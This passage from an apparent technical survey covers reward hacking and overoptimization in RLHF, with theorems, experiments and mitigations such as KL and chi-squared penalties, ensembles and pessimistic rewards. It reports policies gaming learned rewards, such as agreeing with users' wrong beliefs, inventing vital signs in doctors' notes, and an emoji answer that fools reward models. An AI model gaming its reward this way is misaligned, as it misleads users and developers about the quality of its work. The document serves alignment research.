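These worst-case theorems prove that a harmful reward model can fit the data, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. The policy may also fail to find the overrated answers, because algorithms such as PPO reinforce an answer in proportion to how often the policy writes it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified policy that training on the learned reward gives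 nearly the same policy as training on the true one if the wrongly scored answers start out rare enough. How rare they must be depends exponentially on the length of training, so the protection weakens quickly as training continues.

A merged agent could discount the score of 2 or ask a person before acting on it, but a policy trained only on the scores gets no indication that this one is based on almost no data.

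### Can an imperfect reward be safe to optimize?

Developers might hope for a reward model that leaves things out but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this property. A proxy reward is *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise, it is *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

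In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot always cleans the same set of rooms.

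Without that last condition, the robot may also act at random, and the proxy becomes hackable. A policy that cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing has a proxy reward and a true reward of 1.2. A policy that always cleans the attic and kitchen has a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of 2. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though that policy's true reward is lower.

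A proxy reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. For example, suppose a policy chooses among three answers. Each policy is then a point in a triangle, and its position gives the probability of each answer. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of those probabilities, so policies of equal value lie on parallel straight lines. If the proxy's lines are at even a slight angle to the true reward's lines, then from any point inside the triangle, moving in some direction raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

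The argument works even on a small patch of the triangle, so it still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic. Useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but language models sample words from probabilities that training changes gradually, so their possible policies don't form a finite list.

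Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and then checking it before deployment. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy reward as hackable even if it disagrees with the true reward only about policies that training would never reach, and a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice.

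*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a useful definition of reward hacking should instead set a threshold for the true reward. It proposes that hacking occurs when the proxy is correlated with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior, but optimizing the proxy gives a policy with less true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition. By this threshold, the chatbot passes when $\beta$ is 0.2, because its true reward is 0.80, up from 0.60, and fails when $\beta$ is 0.1.

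### Errors on high-scoring answers count exponentially more

If every imperfect proxy is hackable, it matters which errors do the most damage. The answer follows from the formula for the best policy under the KL-penalized objective:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. When $\beta$ is 0.1, raising an answer's score by one point makes it about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others.

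In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyzed a case where the true values of answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the reward model gives out the same set of scores, possibly to the wrong answers. When the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy puts 63% of its probability on the top-scoring tenth of answers and less than 1% on the bottom half. If the reward model reverses the order of the best half, the average true value rises from 0.50 to about 0.63 as the penalty weakens, then falls back toward 0.50. A reward model that scores only the best tenth correctly comes close to the best possible result once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

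Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with rubrics. They had a language model refine each rubric by comparing excellent answers and adding criteria that distinguished them. On health questions, the policy trained on the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons against a stronger model, and the one trained on the refined rubrics won 34.4%. Refining the rubrics with merely good answers led to a win rate of 22.4%.

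*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata et al., 2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward, $r^*$, of the policy it produces. It studies a small neural network that must learn the one feature on which $r^*$ depends. The ideal training loss multiplies each squared error by $e^{r^*/\beta}$, so that mistakes on the best answers count most. Developers cannot compute this weight because they do not know $r^*$. They can instead compute a substitute from an earlier, frozen reward model, but the bound on lost reward then gains an extra factor, which is large when that model's highest scores are concentrated in a narrow region. Lowering $\beta$ makes the policy pursue reward more aggressively but also magnifies the reward model's errors. The paper therefore derives a range of acceptable values for $\beta$, which is narrower when the frozen model is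 imperfect.

A more general bound comes from Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Let $J$ be the KL-penalized objective computed with the true reward, $\pi_{r^*}$ and $\pi_r$ the best policies for the true and learned rewards, and $\rho$ the distribution of answers that people labeled. Then

$$J(\pi_{r^*}) - J(\pi_r) \le \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C\; \mathrm{Var}_\rho(r^* - r)$$

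The variance measures the reward model's error on the labeled answers. The *coverage factor* $C$ is the largest ratio of any answer's probability to its share of the labels, under $\pi_{r^*}$, $\pi_r$ or any policy on the path between them. In the chatbot example with $\beta$ at 0.1, the error variance is only 0.004, but the emoji answer goes from 0.1% of the labels to 97% of the policy's output, so $C$ is about 970 and the bound is about 19. The actual loss is about 1.6, so the bound is loose, but it is correct that poor coverage is the danger. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) gives an exact formula for the KL divergence between $\pi_{r^*}$ and $\pi_r$. The divergence depends on the variance of the error under the policies on that path, so accuracy on the starting policy's answers is not enough to keep the two policies close.

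Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this with trivia questions in which the user states a wrong belief. The starting model gave the user's wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimizing it against a judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. The researchers then corrected the judge with true labels on 256 answers drawn from the starting model. About 97% of those answers were already right, so the labels rarely exposed the judge's mistake, and the error rate after optimization was still above 33%. When they instead drew from a distribution that favored answers an optimized policy might give, about half the answers were wrong, and the error rate after optimization fell to 2.1%.

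A second experiment used summaries of doctor visits. The judge rewarded complete notes, even when they contained invented vital signs. Notes with at least three invented vital signs made up 1.6% of the starting model's output. The researchers had another model revise the judge's rubric after seeing eight labeled notes. When those notes came from the starting model, the share rose to 19.8% during training. When they came from the other distribution, it fell to 1.0%. In both experiments, the researchers gathered the labels before the final training run, not while the policy was changing.

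### What accuracy scores leave out

Developers usually compare reward models by *ranking accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks correctly. This measure counts every mistake equally, however likely the policy is to exploit it.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) trained the same policy separately with two judges that write out their reasoning. The judges' accuracies on three standard benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. With one judge the policy kept improving, and with the other its performance collapsed, although the reward rose steadily in both runs. On one benchmark, the judge whose policy collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other. A judge might, for instance, correctly prefer the more sympathetic of two replies but give that reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such verdicts can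 learn to add bullet points rather than sympathy. A comparison of two judges cannot prove that the unsound reasons caused the collapse, but it shows that training with nearly equally accurate judges can have opposite results.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy can improve extremely slowly even when the reward model ranks every answer correctly. This happens when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to write. Under their lower bound on training time, cutting the variance of those scores by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so no single accuracy figure can rank reward models for every policy.

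Some reward model errors even help training. Shang and colleagues show that a policy can get stuck on mediocre answers that it already writes often, and that scoring those answers too low can push it toward better ones. They also built versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to the errors most harmful to a particular policy. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

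## How much quality does overoptimization cost, and how far does caution limit it?

When a policy trains on a learned reward, its true reward usually rises, peaks and then falls while the reward model's score keeps climbing. Better reward models and more human comparisons raise the peak, though extra comparisons raise it very slowly. Developers can also train more cautiously, by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point or by lowering scores that look unreliable. Caution prevents much of the loss when errors affect only rare answers or make several reward models disagree, but it does little about errors that all the available reward models share.

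### The rise and fall of the true reward

Measuring this curve with people would take a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human judges. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimized against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

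They did this with reinforcement learning (PPO) and also with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, but it still shifts which answers come out, by $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. Choosing from 1,000 answers amounts to 5.9 nats. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold reward:

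$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The starting policy's gold reward is set to 0. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two formulas and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast optimization raises the gold reward at first, and $b$ measures how strongly further optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

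Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2 for best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. The whole gain disappears at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers per prompt, so the compute required stops developers long before then. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the policy can keep moving for as long as training continues. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

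Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$. In the invented example, halving $b$ doubles the peak to 2.5. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. They compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later work found a different pattern.

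Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the optimizer's curse, which comes from noise in the scores. This noise slows the gain in quality but does not reverse it. They think the fall in quality comes mostly from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

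Experiments with a gold model cannot measure the whole loss in quality, because they treat the gold model's labels as correct by definition, and real labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may not hold for policies capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

### What more comparisons can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Developers collect $M$ comparisons, and the policy may move at most $K$ nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. However the developers train the reward model,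 the average gain in true reward satisfies

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has one part for each term in the minimum. For the KL term, a standard inequality implies that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any $t > 0$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The data part of the formula comes from counting answers. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers and gives no information about the rest, so picking any of the rest gains nothing on average. At most about $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to a given prompt. Even if the developers knew exactly which of these was best, their gain would be limited, because the best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of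 choosing an answer that nobody compared.

With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 0.001, $2pM$ is 600 and $\log 601$ is about 6.4. A budget of 2 nats allows a gain of at most $2\sigma$, and one of 4.5 nats allows at most $3\sigma$. The limit reaches $3.58\sigma$ at 6.4 nats, and larger budgets don't raise it. To raise it by 12%, to $4\sigma$, the developers would need about 1.5 million comparisons, five times as many.

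This is an upper limit, and a real system can do much worse. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable dataset and reward model can achieve a gain of the same general form if $p\sqrt{2M}$ is at least 4. In the example, $p\sqrt{2M}$ is only 0.77, so there is no guarantee that developers could get close to the limit.

The reward model in that second proof scores each answer by its expected true reward, given all the comparisons. With these scores, a policy's average score equals its average true reward, so choosing a policy for its high score does not make that score an overestimate, and a larger KL budget never makes the best policy worse. In this setting, overoptimization requires scores that differ from those expected values. Nothing guarantees that a trained neural network's scores match them.

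The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers took 1,000 prompts, had one model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts by using it to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers, and recorded the highest gold reward reached as the number of answers varied. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$, 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$, and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

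Returns to data clearly diminish, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. When the labels had no noise, the square-root formula fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm for the two larger proxies, but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, the plain logarithm fitted slightly better. The formula assumes that gold scores follow a bell curve, which they did not, so it worked somewhat outside its assumptions. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use human preferences. They also found each peak by consulting the gold model, whereas developers cannot consult real people at every step.

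### Accurate judges that train worse policies

If data is expensive, developers might instead look for a reward model that predicts judgments more accurately. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether more accurate reward models train better policies and found that they usually did not.

The task was creative writing. The researchers trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, labeled by which story had more votes. On new pairs, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. The researchers then used its verdicts to train two kinds of smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. *Reasoning* judges write an analysis before their verdict. The researchers trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of a group of answers.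 *Direct* judges give only a verdict, and the researchers trained them to imitate the gold judge's choices.

For each prompt, the policy wrote two new stories, a frozen judge picked the better one, and the researchers updated the policy toward it with Direct Preference Optimization. The gold judge then compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

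The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size. Yet when policy size and judge size were the same, policies trained with the direct judge reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, which used the smallest policy, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked 35 points higher. The direct judge's average advantage over all eight settings was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons. The 95% interval for the advantage was entirely above zero in five of the eight.

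Training a judge for longer could have the same effect. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Raychev and colleagues call this mismatch the *evaluator-rewarder gap*. Agreement is measured on a fixed set of stories of the kind the judge was built to assess, but during policy training the judge has to score whatever the policy currently writes.

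The policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. Larger policies began to decline sooner, which differs from what Gao and colleagues saw with their two policies. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the recorded training ended at around step 460. Larger judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter direct judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak from 1488 to 1719.

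The experiment does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training policies, because the reasoning and direct judges were also trained by different methods. The gold judge was a direct judge from the same model family, so it may share preferences with the direct judges. A different, larger model compared 80 pairs of stories and preferred those from the direct judges' policies in 42, which is too close to half to be conclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy opened with the same line, which few human readers would count as good writing. The intervals also don't include variation between repeated training runs.

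A developer can sometimes test how useful a reward model would be for training without training a policy. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) use the formula for the best KL-penalized policy under a candidate reward model to estimate that policy's true reward. They sample answers from the starting policy and take a weighted average of their true rewards, where each answer's weight is $e^{r/\beta}$ and $r$ is its score from the candidate reward model. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, but small values of $\beta$ needed more.

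This test is least reliable when errors are rare. In the earlier chatbot example, the overrated emoji answer came up once in 1,000 times, so a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing it. The estimated true reward for a $\beta$ of 0.1 would then be almost exactly 1, when the real figure is 0.03.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot limit

The usual form of caution is the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found worked like stopping training early. In their experiments, a policy trained with the penalty stayed closer to its starting point, but at any given distance its gold reward was no higher than without the penalty. They note that this result may depend on their training settings.

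The penalty limits overoptimization only for some kinds of error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

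Suppose the chance that a reward model overrates an answer by more than $t$ is $1/t^3$, however good the answer really is. A policy could give answers overrated by more than 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 15, its true reward would stay the same, and its KL divergence from the original policy would be only 0.15 nats. If it instead gave answers overrated by more than 100,000 in 0.01% of cases, its average score would rise by the same amount, but its KL divergence would be only 0.0024 nats. By choosing rarer and more extreme answers, a policy can raise its average score without limit while its KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

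The trick does not work when the errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, either version would raise the score by about 10 and the KL divergence by about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded and also light-tailed, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

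They then examined two open reward models. They used each to score 30,000 random strings of text, used the larger one to score 16,000 strings written by a language model, and searched for strings that the larger one would overrate. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that used the best string from the search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in score, for a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. A stronger search might have found worse errors, and a different reward model might have more of them.

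Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, which light tails do not explain. Kwa and colleagues think it fell because the reward model's errors depend on the true reward. In their example, a reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for ordinary ones. Almost every answer with an extremely high score is then an ordinary answer with a large error, so raising the score further stops helping. The true reward falls only if the features that earn high scores also make answers worse, as excessive length does.

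Developers can rule out infinite rewards by capping the scores, but a cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If its reward has a ceiling and a floor, the agent has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

A KL penalty helps keep small reward errors from causing large regret, but only for some kinds of error, and it restricts good changes as much as bad ones. When Raychev and colleagues lowered the corresponding setting in their training from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122. At those settings, caution was reducing quality more than overoptimization was. KL divergence is also a poor measure of how much reward a policy has gained. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence and found that best-of-n came close to it, while PPO, GRPO and Direct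 Preference Optimization stayed well below. Near the top of the divergence range, however, best-of-n needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt.

### A stricter penalty on rare answers

A different penalty can stop a policy from making rare answers common. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

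$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1$$

In the heavy-tailed example, a policy that gives answers overrated by more than 1,000 in 1% of cases has a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The more extreme version has an even smaller KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10 million.

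The chi-squared divergence also limits the damage from reward errors directly. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on an answer. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(e)\;\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The left side is the change in average error as the policy moves away from the starting policy. The variance on the right depends only on the starting policy's answers, so developers can measure it on those answers. In the chatbot example, that variance is 0.004. If training keeps the chi-squared divergence below 10, the average error changes by less than 0.2, whatever score the policy is trained to maximize. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the policy in that example has a chi-squared divergence of about 940 and an average error of 1.94.

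*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) applies this idea to learning from preferences, using a penalty that combines the chi-squared and KL divergences. With such a penalty, small errors ensure small regret under much weaker conditions than with a KL penalty. The errors can have heavy tails, as long as their variance is finite and developers estimate it well. But a few hundred samples might easily miss the emoji answer and give an estimated variance of zero.

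Limiting the chi-squared divergence holds back good answers that the starting policy rarely writes. With a limit of 10, an answer it writes once in 1,000 times can rise to only about 10% of the output, even if it is the best answer available. Raising it to 50% would take a chi-squared divergence of about 249, compared with a KL divergence of 2.8 nats. A policy under the chi-squared limit can still improve by choosing among answers it already writes fairly often, but it can hardly learn to prefer new ones.

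### Combining several reward models

Distance penalties treat rare answers the same whether they are good or overrated. An *ensemble*, a set of reward models trained separately for the same task, can help tell them apart. If the models' errors differ, when one model overrates an answer, the others usually will not.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This table applies them to invented scores for the chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb:

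| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji answer that fools one model | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | -1.68 |
| Emoji answer that fools all five | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal that also offers other help | 3, 3, 2.5, 1, 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.45 |

If one model is badly wrong, the mean still ranks the emoji answer above a plain refusal, but the two cautious rules do not. However, taking the lowest score also ranks the helpful refusal below the plain one, because one model gives it a low score. None of these rules corrects an error that all five models make.

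Coste and colleagues built their ensembles from five copies of the same pretrained model, varying only the random seed for the final training. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues with openly available models and data, and in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n on up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented any fall in the gold reward, while the mean did so only when the labels had no noise. The final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

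With PPO, the cautious rules reduced the fall in quality but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the fall without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, stopping it took a weight of 0.2, and the policy ended up substantially worse. In this experiment, at least, using an ensemble made much of the usual KL penalty unnecessary.

Averaging reward models also reduces how much the highest score overstates an answer's quality. In the earlier example with 100 answers, the top-scoring one had an average score of 3.55 and an average true quality of 1.77. Using the mean of five such reward models with independent errors lowers the score to 2.75 and raises the true quality to 2.29. If half of each model's error variance is common to all five, the true quality is only 1.98, and even an unlimited number of models would raise it only to 2.05.

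Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy trained on the average of all the reward models the same procedure could produce, so it inherits any bias in that average. The remaining gap shrinks like one over the square root of the ensemble's size, so halving it can take four times as many models.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Their disagreement grew as a policy was trained against one of them.

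Reward models that shared their pretraining scored answers more similarly and tended to overrate the same ones. Ensembles with different pretraining therefore produced better policies than ensembles that differed only in their final training, and both did better than a single reward model. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated overoptimization. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats. Every reward model in the ensemble gave these outputs high scores because all of them had been trained on the same human preferences. An ensemble also adds no information that its members lack, so a policy with more information than all of them can still exploit the difference.

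Taking the lowest score from several reward models can also go wrong, because human comparisons determine only the differences between a model's scores. One model may score every answer to a prompt 10 points higher than another does, and the lowest score would then always come from the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in every compared pair close to zero.

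Pretraining five models takes far more computation than fine-tuning five copies of one, and running any ensemble takes extra memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces these demands with reward models that share one network and differ only in a final layer, and it uses their lowest score. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Sharing a network may have a drawback, because the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models with more in common are likely to share more mistakes. Researchers also disagree about the best way to combine the scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score worked worse than the alternatives they tried.

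### Lowering uncertain scores

The three rules for combining scores turn out to be versions of one formula. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace each answer's single score with a probability distribution over its possible rewards. They then imagine an adversary who may shift that distribution toward lower rewards but pays a KL penalty for doing so. The worst the adversary can do gives the reward that the policy should train on:

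$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\beta\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The formula approaches the mean reward as $\beta$ grows, because the adversary can change less, and approaches the lowest possible reward as $\beta$ nears zero. If the rewards are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula reduces to $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with its weight set by $\beta$. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ as in the policy's KL penalty, which would save developers from tuning a separate setting.

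The variance rule can be inaccurate when the scores are not normally distributed. For the emoji answer that one of the five models scores too highly, the full formula gives 0.22 when $\beta$ is 1, but the variance rule gives -1.68, which is lower than any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few models are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. The variance is also hard to estimate from five models, with a typical error of about 71%. For heavy-tailed uncertainty, they suggest training on a low percentile of the distribution instead. They report no experiments testing either recommendation.

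All of this depends on uncertainty being a good guide to error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. Its method lowers an action's reward when several estimates of the action's long-run value disagree or when the people rating it disagree. This cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with other methods, but the tests used small grid worlds, simulated robots and simulated raters. Raters can also disagree without the reward being wrong, since people can reasonably want different things, and they can agree because they all make the same mistake.

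Aouad and colleagues cite an earlier proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the data covers the right answers. When uncertainty tracks error, a pessimistic reward keeps an answer from winning merely because its reward estimate is uncertain. This weakens the optimizer's curse and prevents small errors from causing large regret, but the policy also passes over good answers that the reward models have not learned to recognize.

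An agent that treated learning and acting as one problem would not choose pessimism, however, because it would maximize the average reward once it could learn nothing more. Hahami and colleagues also use a Bayesian argument to derive a version of their formula in which uncertainty raises an answer's reward instead of lowering it. Subtracting for uncertainty is a safeguard in case the agent's beliefs are wrong.

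Pessimism also does not make the policy ask a human. In the off-switch example, the action is worth either +4 or -5. Acting at once gets 0.4 on average, while waiting for a human who knows which value is correct gets 2.4. With $\beta$ at 1, the pessimistic formula values the action at about -4.1, so the policy shuts down and gets 0.

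## What goes wrong between a separate actor and critic?

Besides the reward model, standard RLHF trains a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will collect. A critic can steer the policy in the wrong direction and tends to predict too much reward. The rewards received during training correct many of its mistakes, but nothing in the training loop corrects a frozen reward model.

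### How an actor and a critic learn together

In an *actor-critic* method, the policy is the actor, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The actor does something, such as writing an answer.
2. The environment or the reward model returns a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the critic's prediction from the reward. The difference, called the *advantage*, shows whether the action turned out better than expected, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat actions with a positive advantage.
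4. The critic's prediction moves toward the reward that arrived.

In the earlier South African example, the starting policy has an average score of 0.8, so an accurate critic predicts 0.8. The Ramaphosa answer has an advantage of 1.2, and the Zuma answer has an advantage of -0.3. After training, the policy's average score is 1.75, and the critic's prediction has to rise to match. The reward model's scores of 2 and 0.5 never change. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, a fixed reward model gives the policy a stable objective, but the critic has to track a changing policy, so PPO updates the critic after every batch.

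If the reward model swapped the two scores, the critic would learn to predict the swapped scores accurately. Developers therefore can't use the critic's accuracy to judge whether the proxy reward matches the true one.

In long tasks, the reward may come many steps after the action that earned it. Many critics therefore learn by *bootstrapping*, which means the training target is the next reward plus the critic's own prediction of the rewards after that. This speeds up learning, but an error in one prediction becomes part of the target for another.

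### When an imperfect critic is good enough

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that a critic can be wrong about the value of every action and still steer the actor correctly. They start from a formula for how the policy's total reward $G$ changes with its parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta G = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; Q(s,a)$$

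Here $d(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the true future reward from taking action $a$ there. Nobody knows $Q$, so the actor uses a critic $f_w$ with parameters $w$. The substitution leaves the gradient exactly right under two conditions. The critic must have converged to the best fit, in squared error, on the current policy's behavior, and its features must be *compatible* with the actor's:

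$$\nabla_w f_w(s,a) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Under these conditions, the critic's remaining errors cancel out in every direction in which the policy can move.

Suppose a policy writes answers A, B and C equally often, their true values are 1, 0 and 3, and its only parameter shifts probability from B to A. A compatible critic has one feature, which is +1 for A, -1 for B and 0 for C. Its best fit is 0.5, -0.5 and 0. All three values are wrong, but the gap between A and B is correctly 1, so the policy shifts toward A. Suppose instead that the critic predicts value from length alone, and the answers are one, two and three sentences long. Its best fit is 1/3, 4/3 and 7/3. These values are closer to the truth overall, but they put B above A, so the policy shifts toward the worse answer.

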